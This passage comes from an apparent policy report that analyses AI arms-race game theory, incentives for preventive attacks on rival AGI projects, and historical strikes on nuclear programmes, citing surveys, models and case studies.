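The harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if the risk is the same whichever side deploys. If a government believes its own system is safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to deploy first, which the paper calls the "saviour premium". Suppose it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. In the earlier example, the value at which it prefers to deploy first falls from 5 to 2.5. If D is 40 instead of 20, it falls to zero. So the governments most worried about catastrophe could be in the greatest hurry to deploy, if they trust their own engineers more than their rival's.

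According to the paper, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have used this reasoning to justify their companies' work. The paper also argues that a limited AI disaster probably wouldn't slow the race, because it might convince governments that the danger is greater without making them trust their rivals' precautions. But by the same formula, a government that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to wait.

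Restraint also matters more if the loser of the race can still cause a catastrophe. Both models assume that the race ends with the first system, so only the winner's precautions count. If each racing state instead creates a separate 15% risk, whether it wins or loses, the total risk is 15% with one racer and about 28% with two. In the simplified pause-or-race case, a state would then pause even against a racing rival if C were above about 2.8. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

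Whether the risks add up across projects depends partly on whether the first superintelligence could stop others from being built. If it could, the precautions of whoever lost the race would hardly matter. Leaders who believe most strongly that being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage therefore have the least reason to hold back alone, though they may have good reason to want an agreement.

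### How well supported is the 15% risk?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* defends its 15% figure with surveys of AI researchers. It reports a median forecast of around 5% for human extinction, and cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. These answers make 15% plausible, but the paper doesn't show how the figure follows from them. The 38% to 51% range is also the share of researchers who see a danger, which is different from the probability of that danger.

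Rendall and colleagues cite another result from Grace's survey, in which 40% of researchers gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That result isn't conclusive either, since power-seeking AI might emerge without causing a catastrophe.

The model requires an estimate of how much racing adds to the risk, but none of these figures compares racing with pausing. The model also assumes that a pause removes the danger completely. If a pause left a 5% risk, C would have to be 3.75 in the simplified case, up from 2.3.

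How much the exact figure matters depends on what cutting corners achieves. In the simplified case, any racer beats any state that pauses, however small the risk it takes. In the full model, the gain in speed is proportional to the precautions that the racer skips. The table shows how large C must be for two equally capable states to sustain a mutual pause, with σ at 0.1 in the full model:

| Risk of catastrophe when racing | C needed in the simplified case | C needed in the full model |
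|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 9 | 2.9 |
| 15% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If taking a small risk can win the race, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% would have to fear catastrophe about four times as much as one that puts it at 15% to stop racing. If small risks add only a little speed, it would have to fear catastrophe less than twice as much. Nobody has measured how much speed a given risk adds in developing superintelligence, so stronger evidence for the 15% figure would settle only part of the question.

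*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if, compared with the status quo, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. The post cites probabilities of at least 10% from Amodei and Musk, and quotes Altman calling the risk "not zero" and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling it "definitely non-zero". It concludes that, by the companies' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. But governments would have to make any such agreement, and they may judge the danger differently.

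### Whether leaders believe in the danger

The danger of losing control can't restrain leaders who dismiss it, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may do so because they have no experience of superintelligence. They criticise James Fearon for seeming to discount the threat on the grounds that nobody can yet conceive of such a system. They reply that something hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They also worry that early success in aligning AGI could breed complacency, as decades without nuclear war have done. The perceived risk might then fall just as the systems became more dangerous.

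*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is more optimistic and argues that leaders' fear of losing control is growing. It cites opinion polls, a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by researchers and company heads, the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at that year's Bletchley Park summit in Britain. Several governments then founded AI safety institutes. These actions show that governments were paying attention to the danger, but not that any considered it bad enough to give up a chance of winning. Most of the evidence also dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

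Even leaders who accept the estimate may decide to race. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who took the slogan literally would consider defeat worse than extinction and, in the simplified case, would race unless a catastrophe seemed more likely than not. A team at maximum enmity in the Armstrong model comes close to this view of defeat.

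The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the risk that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Two leaders who agreed on the probability of catastrophe could therefore make opposite choices.

This makes it hard to test the models against what governments do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* says its results fit the events of 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up AI development while experts warned of catastrophe. But the two countries might have done the same if their leaders had doubted the warnings, or had believed them and thought victory was worth the risk.

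## When would a group that is falling behind attack first?

A group that cannot catch up might still be able to stop the leader by force. Most models of racing and pausing leave this out because they let each side choose only its own speed. Political scientists have studied preventive attacks for decades, and their work helps identify what a government would have to believe before attacking a rival's unfinished superintelligence.

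### Why rivals fight when they could bargain

War is puzzling because it destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting whether or not it won. War is then worth 30 to each state (half of 100, minus 20), so both would do better with any division that gave each more than 30, such as an even split. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one.

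One reason is private information. Each state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and may gain by exaggerating them. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney repeats a story that Soviet fighter planes circled back during military parades so that foreign observers would count them twice. If both states overrate their chances of winning, there may be no settlement that satisfies both.

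The commitment problem can cause a war even when nobody is mistaken about anything. Suppose two states each hold 50, but one is growing stronger and will soon be able to force the other down to 10. The declining state can get 30 by fighting now. To avoid a war, the rising state might promise to leave it 40, which would be better for both of them than fighting. But nothing will force the rising state to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state therefore expects to end up with 10, and attacks now to get 30.

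The rising state could try to make concessions in advance, while it is still weak. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed why this fails if the shift in power is large and fast. In a slow shift, the declining state loses little at each step and the rising state has time to compensate it, but before a sudden shift, the most the rising state can offer is everything for one short period, and the declining state can't rely on its promises after that.

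In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of winning a war is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the rise has to be more than 25 points. If it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough.

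Conceding something can cause the same problem if it is a source of power. Powell's example is the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips might be similar, since a state that gave some up to settle one dispute would be weaker in the next.

Powell also describes a reason for war that requires no shift in power. A state may attack because deterring its rival indefinitely costs more than trying to remove the threat. If the declining state in the example had to spend 25 of its 50 on keeping up, it would have 25 left, which is less than the 30 it could expect from war. An expensive, open-ended AI race could give a group the same reason to attack.

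### How certain the attacker has to be

A declining state can't be sure that its rival will succeed. If the chance that power shifts is q, waiting is worth 50 − 40q to the declining state, because it keeps 50 if power doesn't shift and 10 if it does. Attacking is worth 30, so attacking is better than waiting only if the shift is more than 50% likely.

If nuclear retaliation raises the attacker's losses from 20 to 200, attacking is worth −150. Waiting is worth at least 10 even if the shift is certain, so the state should wait however sure it is. A government might still prefer to fight if it expected something far worse than a poor settlement. For example, if it thought a rival with superintelligence would exterminate its people, it might value that outcome below −150.

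Nuclear weapons also protect the state that loses the race. Fearon argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If this let the weaker state keep 35 after the shift instead of 10, attacking would be worse than waiting, even at the original cost of 20.

Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. That belief makes waiting look much worse, because the state would soon have nothing to protect it. But it doesn't make attacking any less dangerous, since the rival still has nuclear weapons. The government would be choosing between two possible disasters, and the theory can't predict its choice unless we know which it fears more.

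### Acting on suspicion

So far, the example has assumed that the rising state grows stronger without choosing to. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in military strength. If the investment is perfectly visible, rivals can deter it by threatening a preventive war. In the example, the rising state would keep 50 if it didn't start a weapons programme, but openly starting one would provoke an attack and leave it with 30.

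Secrecy weakens this deterrent. A state that completes its programme undetected gets a payoff of 90, so starting one is worthwhile if the chance of staying hidden is more than one in three. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. A state with no programme could then be attacked anyway, which gives it less reason not to start one.

The attacker may doubt both that the programme exists and that it will succeed. If a government is 80% sure that its rival has a secret programme and gives such a programme a 60% chance of success, the chance of a shift is 48%, just too low for war to be worthwhile. But the attacker may lose much less from sabotage than from war. If it lost 5 instead of 20 and the attack worked equally well, the government would act on any chance above 12.5%. Near that threshold, about seven attacks in eight would hit a rival whose programme did not exist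 or would have failed.

AI projects are hard to assess from outside. Delaney thinks foreign governments can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images, but can't easily tell which algorithms are running there or how capable the resulting systems are. Judging capability will become harder as developers keep their most advanced models for internal use, though spies inside a project could reveal a good deal.

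*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's project would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. This is a good reason to expect governments to hesitate before bombing a great power, but they might launch cheap, covert attacks on much weaker evidence. If outsiders can't tell what a project has achieved, they also can't deter it from going ahead in secret.

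Knowing more about a rival does not always make war less likely. Powell notes that as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, it became more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Delaney tentatively favours more openness about AI capabilities, but recognises that a country could become more worried, and more dangerous, as it learned how far its rival had progressed.

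### Fear of being attacked first

A state that isn't losing ground may still attack because it expects its rival to. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Between states, this fear is a motive for a pre-emptive attack rather than a preventive one.

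The strength of this fear depends on how much a state gains by attacking first. Suppose again that each state holds 50 and loses 20 in a war, but that a state that attacks first wins 60% of the time. If both attack at once, each wins half the time. A state that is sure its rival will wait should also wait, because attacking would leave it with an average of 40 instead of 50. A state that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to attack does better by attacking too.

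If attacking first raised the chance of victory to 65%, a state would need to be only 25% sure that its rival was about to attack. If it raised the chance to 75%, attacking first would be worth 55 to either state. No division of 100 could give both of them that much, so they might fight even if neither had been suspicious at first. Powell sees the same commitment problem here, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and the rival can't credibly promise not to.

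If a group that is falling behind in an AI race has a reason to launch a preventive attack, the leader could have a reason to strike first. A leader that expected an attack on its data centres might try to disable the other group's hackers or missiles beforehand. That risk would give the group that is behind a reason to attack sooner, even if it had not yet decided whether to attack.

Root models this kind of interaction between the United States and China. His first game is a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but both choose sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, then repeated play, and finally pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

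In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, by contrast, restraint became possible because each country could punish the other for racing. Adding a military strike to the game can remove that protection, because a country that can no longer speed up can't punish its rival. In their game with nine expected rounds before AGI, mutual restraint was worth 15 to each country, while racing alone against a rival that never responded was worth 25. A strike that left the rival unable to respond would therefore be worthwhile if the attacker lost less than 10 by striking.

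### What leaders would have to believe about AGI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies the theory of preventive war to AGI. RAND, an American research organisation, published the latest version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The framework has four variables, all of which depend on what leaders believe.

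The first is the expected shift in the balance of power. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research, explains that the risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because countries that are behind may feel they have time to catch up. The risk is higher if AI systems can improve themselves and change the military balance very quickly.

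The second variable is how well an attack would work. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, destroying them might stop a rival or set it back by years. An attack may achieve little if the rival has spread its computing across many protected sites. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity.

The third is how much the attack would harm the country that launches it, including through retaliation. The fourth is whether its leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They may expect a war, or excessive demands once the rival is stronger. A country that trusts its rival not to start a war or make such demands has little reason to attack, however powerful the rival becomes.

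The table shows how much each of these beliefs matters by changing one number at a time in the earlier example. The figures are only illustrative.

| What changes in the example | Chance of a shift above which attacking is better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The declining state would keep 25 after the shift, not 10 | 80% |
| An attack would succeed 40% of the time, not 50% | 75% |
| An attack would cost 5, not 20 | 12.5% |
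| A stronger rival would be only 50% likely to exploit its strength | Never better |

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their conditions for an attack help explain why. Leaders would have to believe that a rival's AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that using force wouldn't lead to a general war that destroyed them anyway. Burdette and Demelash warn that leaders who believed all of this might go to war.

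These conditions are hard to meet, but they depend on one another. A government that is convinced of the danger may persuade itself that a strike would work and that its rival would not dare to retaliate. So even if the probability of war is low today, it could rise quickly if leaders changed their minds about AGI.

### Why the leader may be likelier to attack

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. So the most likely attacker may be the leading country, if it fears losing its lead.

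The paper's variables suggest several reasons why a laggard might be less likely to attack first than a state that already had AGI. The state with AGI would know much more about what AGI could do, while the laggard would have to act on a forecast. The state with AGI might also be able to use it to attack more effectively and limit the damage from retaliation. A laggard would have to attack a rival that was already ahead and might be about to become much stronger.

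Suppose a state with a monopoly on AGI holds 90 out of 100 and would fall to 50 if its rival caught up. If it has a 90% chance of winning a war and would lose 10 in the fighting, attacking is worth 80, so it should attack if the rival is more than 25% likely to catch up. The laggard in the original example also stood to lose 40, but it had to be more than 50% sure of that loss before attacking made sense.

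This reasoning assumes that a second AGI would greatly weaken the first state's position. If first-mover advantages lasted, the leader could let its rival catch up without losing much, and the rival would have more reason to fight before the leader finished. The reasoning also assumes that a monopoly on AGI would protect the leader from retaliation. If war reduced the leader's payoff by 200, attacking would be worth −110, and the leader would do better to share the technology.

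American policy researchers are already considering whether the United States might use force in this way. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might try to prevent China from building AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, which would be an alternative to destroying it.

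But CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost, and that might sometimes be impractical. The shift in power could then be smaller and slower than leaders feared, which would weaken the case for attacking. AGI might also emerge gradually or out of sight, so a state might not know it had a monopoly to defend.

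### A more pessimistic view

Delaney thinks AI creates a particularly severe commitment problem. Countries that break treaties usually face some punishment, such as losing trade or military partners. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such punishments and break any promise it made before it had the advantage. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. Its rivals would then depend on its goodwill to keep their sovereignty.

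He concludes that rivals could have a strong self-interested case for what he calls "pre-emptive" war, which this report calls preventive war. But he thinks they would much rather accept the superintelligence than risk a nuclear war if its owner could guarantee to share the economic benefits and leave other countries alone. The difficulty is making the guarantee believable. One idea he wants to investigate is a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country dominate others.

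A commenter on Delaney's essay put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, arguing that a superintelligence would struggle to disable all of a rival's nuclear forces and that there are potential defences against drone swarms and other new weapons. Another commenter expected superintelligence to look mostly like a benign commercial product, and its military uses to develop too gradually to cause alarm.

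Their disagreement can determine whether an attack is justified in the original example. Suppose a rival is 90% likely to build a superintelligence and, if it does, 60% likely to gain a decisive advantage. The overall chance of a shift is then 54%, just enough to justify an attack at a cost of 20. If the chance of a decisive advantage is only 10%, the overall chance is 9% and waiting is much better. At a cost of 200, however, even a 54% chance justifies an attack only if the government values domination by its rival at below about −320. Losing the war would be worth −200, so the government would have to consider domination much worse than losing a nuclear war.

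Delaney says his analysis makes war over AI seem more likely than he previously thought, but he does not estimate the probability, so his argument is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely in absolute terms. He makes a strong case that rivals would distrust the leader's promises, but a government could distrust them completely and still decide that a nuclear war would be worse.

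### What to tell governments

If belief in AGI's power increases the pressure to attack, explaining that power to governments could make war more likely. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asks whether it is better to inform policymakers in depth or to say little and hope that AGI creates stability when it arrives. He notes that most people would immediately favour informing them, but he doesn't think this settles the matter.

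Keeping quiet has a serious weakness because governments may find out anyway. If a government dismissed AGI for years and then learned that a rival had almost built it, the shift in power would seem sudden and leave little time to negotiate. Powell's model predicts war under these conditions. A government that learned earlier could protect its nuclear forces, improve its intelligence gathering or begin talks before it felt cornered.

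Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge their rivals' capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could therefore be more stable. Such a race might reduce the risk of a war based on bad information, but it would also shift power faster and make the commitment problem worse.

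What governments learn about AGI matters as much as whether they learn about it. A briefing that described only AGI's military potential would make waiting look dangerous. Leaders would have reasons to wait if the briefing also covered how slowly new technology can spread, how a nuclear-armed state could still protect itself, and how easily an attack could escalate. Including these reasons would be misleading only if the briefing overstated them, and the evidence for them is at least as good as the evidence that AGI would bring sudden dominance.

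The risk of losing control of a superintelligence is harder to explain safely. A leader that takes the risk seriously has a reason to slow down. But a laggard that takes it seriously may conclude that the leader's project will kill the laggard's people whatever the leader promises, and could attack unless it can see that the leader has slowed down.

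## What have states done when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon?

Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest precedent for a rival's superintelligence. A rival's bomb could shift power substantially, and other governments often had years to decide whether to stop the programme. They considered using force many times, but the states they attacked were usually weaker and had no nuclear weapons.

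### The main cases

Most of the cases below come from *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's survey of attacks and near-attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to about 2012. Stuxnet and the 2025 attack on Iran are additions.

| Case | Options | Outcome | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Preventive war | No attack | Doubt that bombing would win; reluctance to strike first |
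| United States and China, early 1960s | Air strikes, tactical nuclear weapons, Taiwanese saboteurs | No attack; China tested a bomb in 1964 | Military cost; advice that a Chinese bomb would change little |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Strikes on nuclear facilities | No attack | China already had nuclear weapons |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Air strike | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor | Fear for Israel's survival; a single key target |
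| India and Pakistan, 1982–87 | Raid on an enrichment plant, jointly with Israel | India called it off | Fear of condemnation |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Strikes on nuclear facilities | A negotiated deal | Cost of a war; an acceptable bargain |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Air strike by the United States or Israel | Israel destroyed the reactor | A single key target, not yet working |
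| United States, Israel and Iran, late 2000s | Sabotage or air strikes | Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges | Sabotage risked less than open war |
| Israel, United States and Iran, 2025 | Air strikes | Open attack on facilities and scientists | Iran's growing enrichment programme |

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it kept a large lead for several years. Marc Trachtenberg called his history of American strategy from 1949 to 1954 *A "Wasting Asset"* because that lead was bound to shrink. According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread, but it conflicted with an American ideal of never striking first, so leaders often advocated it cryptically. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly advocated a war for peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

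The United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking to preserve it, which counts against Burdette and Demelash's view that a state with a monopoly is the more likely attacker. This is the only case available, since no other state has held a nuclear monopoly, and an AGI might bring a much greater advantage than a few atomic bombs did.

President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union also considered an attack during the border crisis of 1969, when China had already had the bomb for five years.

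Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, justified the 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor by saying that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust. Iran had bombed the same reactor the year before, in the first days of the Iran–Iraq War, but did little damage.

### How often considering an attack leads to one

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They tested rival explanations statistically and found that states were more likely to attack or consider it if they had a history of violent conflict with the country, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

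The coefficient for past conflict in the published version was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. According to a database entry on Fuhrmann and Kreps, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result. This makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't show whether the pattern would hold in new cases. Consistent with the pattern, Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war against each other.

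Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This is surprising, because leaders who held back often gave those reasons. One explanation is that states accept severe consequences when they feel sufficiently threatened. Another is that the data exclude nuclear-armed targets, whose retaliation would be the worst. We can therefore infer little from this finding about whether a government would bomb data centres in the United States or China.

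Fuhrmann's survey also gives a rough estimate of how often states that seriously consider an attack carry one out. It contains 15 pairs of potential attacker and target in which the target had no nuclear weapons, if we count each pair once, treat coalitions as a single attacker and ignore partners who declined to join. Six of the 15 pairs (40%) had led to an attack by 2012. The other nine included Israel and Iran, and the United States and Iran. Israel and the United States both attacked Iran in 2025, which raised the figure to eight of 15 (53%).

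Only four pairs had a nuclear-armed target, and one of these led to an attack, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. Three pairs were among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, including the American plans against China before it had the bomb, and none led to an attack. Three cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk. Even if one in three such confrontations ended in an attack, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none in three cases.

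These rates depend heavily on which cases historians know about. The political scientist Bennett warns that lists of nuclear close calls are incomplete and biased because governments keep records classified. Attacks are harder to hide than plans, so the true rate is probably lower than 53%. If five more governments had secretly considered an attack and decided against it, the rate would fall to eight in 20, or 40%. On the other hand, a state that has held back for years may still attack later, as happened with Iran.

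The 53% figure is also not the chance that a nuclear programme will be attacked, because rivals never seriously planned to attack many of them. Fuhrmann considers an American attack on Britain's programme in the early 1950s unthinkable. Other governments may have given up the idea of a bomb because they feared a preventive war, as Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts, and these cases would not appear in a list of attacks.

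Covert attacks are more common than air strikes. Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, identified 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942. Assassinations were the most frequent, followed by air strikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and, more recently, drone strikes. Seven took place in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Her examples include cyberattacks on American national laboratories, so nuclear weapons have not protected their owners from every kind of interference. Her total is much higher than the number of pairs in Fuhrmann's survey because she counts individual attacks.

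### Why the great powers held back

The most obvious explanation for states' restraint is that attacking was dangerous. American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought a limited strike could lead to a much larger war. More generally, the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe.

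But the United States also held back before 1949, when the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. American planners doubted that an attack would succeed. In May 1949, the historian David Holloway recounts, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Similarly, a government could be far ahead in AI and still not trust it to win a war.

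Officials also doubted that stopping a rival's weapon was worth a war. Robert H. Johnson, of the State Department's policy planning council, wrote two studies arguing that a Chinese bomb would not significantly change the military balance in Asia. Despite its title, The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) concludes only that his work may have contributed to the decision not to attack.

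Norms against attacking another country may restrain a government that cares about its reputation, but states that attacked have seldom faced much of a penalty. Indian officials feared that the world would condemn a raid on Pakistan. George W. Bush wrote that the American air force could have destroyed Syria's reactor "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would create "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor anyway, and few leaders objected. Horschig found that other countries have mostly responded to such attacks with only verbal condemnation, and that their response depends on whether the target complains.

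Some of the restraint was luck. Indira Gandhi approved plans to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called off the raid at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war between the two countries would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if the raid had gone ahead. In 1994, the American defence secretary, William Perry, and his colleagues were "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's programme, until a diplomatic bargain ended the crisis.

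Whether another state would help sometimes mattered too. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, got no encouragement, and didn't attack. But when George W. Bush refused to bomb a Syrian reactor for Israel, Israel bombed it alone. Refusing to help is therefore most likely to prevent an attack if the attacker can't act alone.

Several of these explanations usually applied at once, so we can't say how much each contributed. For the great powers, the likely consequences of attacking and doubts about doing so explain restraint better than norms do. Governments that worried about their reputations still considered extreme measures, including using tactical nuclear weapons against China, and norms alone did not stop Israel or the United States from attacking weaker states.

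### What the attacks achieved

Attacks on rivals' weapons programmes have often destroyed their targets. The Belfer Center's *Preventing Proliferation Consequences and Alternatives to Using Military Force* lists nine attacks or campaigns, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and counts the targets as destroyed in six. But destroying a facility doesn't necessarily stop the programme. In 1943, Allied aircraft bombed a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear project, but this delayed production by only a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States missed some Iraqi nuclear facilities because it didn't know where they were, or even that they existed.

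Scholars still disagree about Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Supporters say it kept Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his country's job easier. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

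So the raid could have slowed Iraq's technical progress while strengthening its determination. Whether Israel gained overall depends on what Iraq would have done without the raid. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and international safeguards should have made it difficult to use for weapons. If Iraq would have kept to peaceful use, the raid led it to start the weapons programme Israel wanted to prevent. If Saddam Hussein would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid may have gained Israel valuable time. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence shows that Iraq had no weapons programme when Israel attacked, but it can't show that Iraq would never have started one.

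Syria did not rebuild its reactor, which looks like a clearer success. But the Israeli research institute INSS (2018) attributes the lasting results in both countries partly to the 2003 Iraq war and Syria's civil war. It also warns that Israel's enemies learned from the two raids and built programmes that are harder to attack. Fuhrmann made the same point about Iran, which had several important facilities, whereas Iraq and Syria each depended on one.

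Stuxnet destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges and delayed its enrichment programme, but did not end it. Shortly before the attack of June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran announced a third enrichment site and more advanced centrifuges.

In that attack, Israel struck nuclear facilities, senior commanders and nuclear scientists, and the United States also attacked nuclear sites. Georgia Tech considers it atypical that Israel openly attacked several scientists at once while also bombing infrastructure, because governments usually kill scientists covertly and one at a time. The Israeli military called its operation pre-emptive, but The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* notes that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech suggested it was preventive self-defence.

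BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) claims that Israel has incapacitated all three countries' weapons-oriented programmes. That judgement was premature for Iran, since further attacks followed in 2026. Iraq's example suggests that the effect of the 2025 strikes on Iran's determination may take years to become clear.

An early attack on a rival's weapons programme is more likely to work, but the attacker is less likely to know that it needs to attack. Israel succeeded against Iraq and Syria when neither was close to building a weapon. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a government that can't see a rival's progress clearly. In the model, the government watches and waits until a weapon seems imminent. As a result, it may wait too long and be surprised, or attack a programme that was less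 advanced than it feared.

### How much depends on the leader

Two leaders can respond differently to the same nuclear programme. Whitlark, in *All Options on the Table*, argues from archival case studies of American presidents and Israeli prime ministers that leaders' own beliefs decide whether they prefer preventive force. Her comparison of Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson is especially useful because both faced China's programme within a short period, while much else stayed the same.

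Kennedy had worried about the spread of nuclear weapons long before he became president, and he doubted that the United States could deter a nuclear-armed Mao Zedong. He asked for military options. Johnson had more faith in deterrence and thought nuclear war less likely. He decided not to act when a Chinese test was imminent. In Whitlark's theory, a leader rules out force only if he is optimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons in general and believes he can deter the particular rival.

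Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, praises her evidence but raises several objections. Kennedy had already ordered the studies, so Johnson had no need to ask for them, and he may have thought it was too late to stop China. After the test, a committee Johnson appointed examined the use of force. Optimism about the spread of nuclear weapons has also been rare among American officials, especially since the Cold War, so it can't easily explain why preventive war has been rare. The administration of George H. W. Bush included well-known pessimists but refused even to discuss force against North Korea, for fear of spoiling its diplomacy.

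Neither president attacked China, and Kennedy died before he had to make a final decision, so comparing them shows more about which options leaders examine than about which they choose. Israel is a better test of what leaders choose, because its prime ministers have wide latitude over such attacks. Georgia Tech reports that Whitlark found the same influence of personal beliefs there.

Leaders' personal judgement might matter even more with a superintelligence than it did with nuclear weapons. Kennedy and Johnson knew what a nuclear explosion could do but disagreed about the political consequences. Today's leaders would also have to judge whether a superintelligence would work, how powerful it would be and whether its builders could control it. A prediction based only on the balance of power could therefore fail if an election brought in a leader who judged these questions differently.

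### Do power transitions usually end in war?

The political scientist Graham Allison studied the broader question of how often war follows when a rising power challenges a ruling one. He identified 16 such cases over the past five centuries and counted 12 (75%) that ended in war. Writers on AI cite this figure as a reason to expect conflict if one country is about to overtake another.

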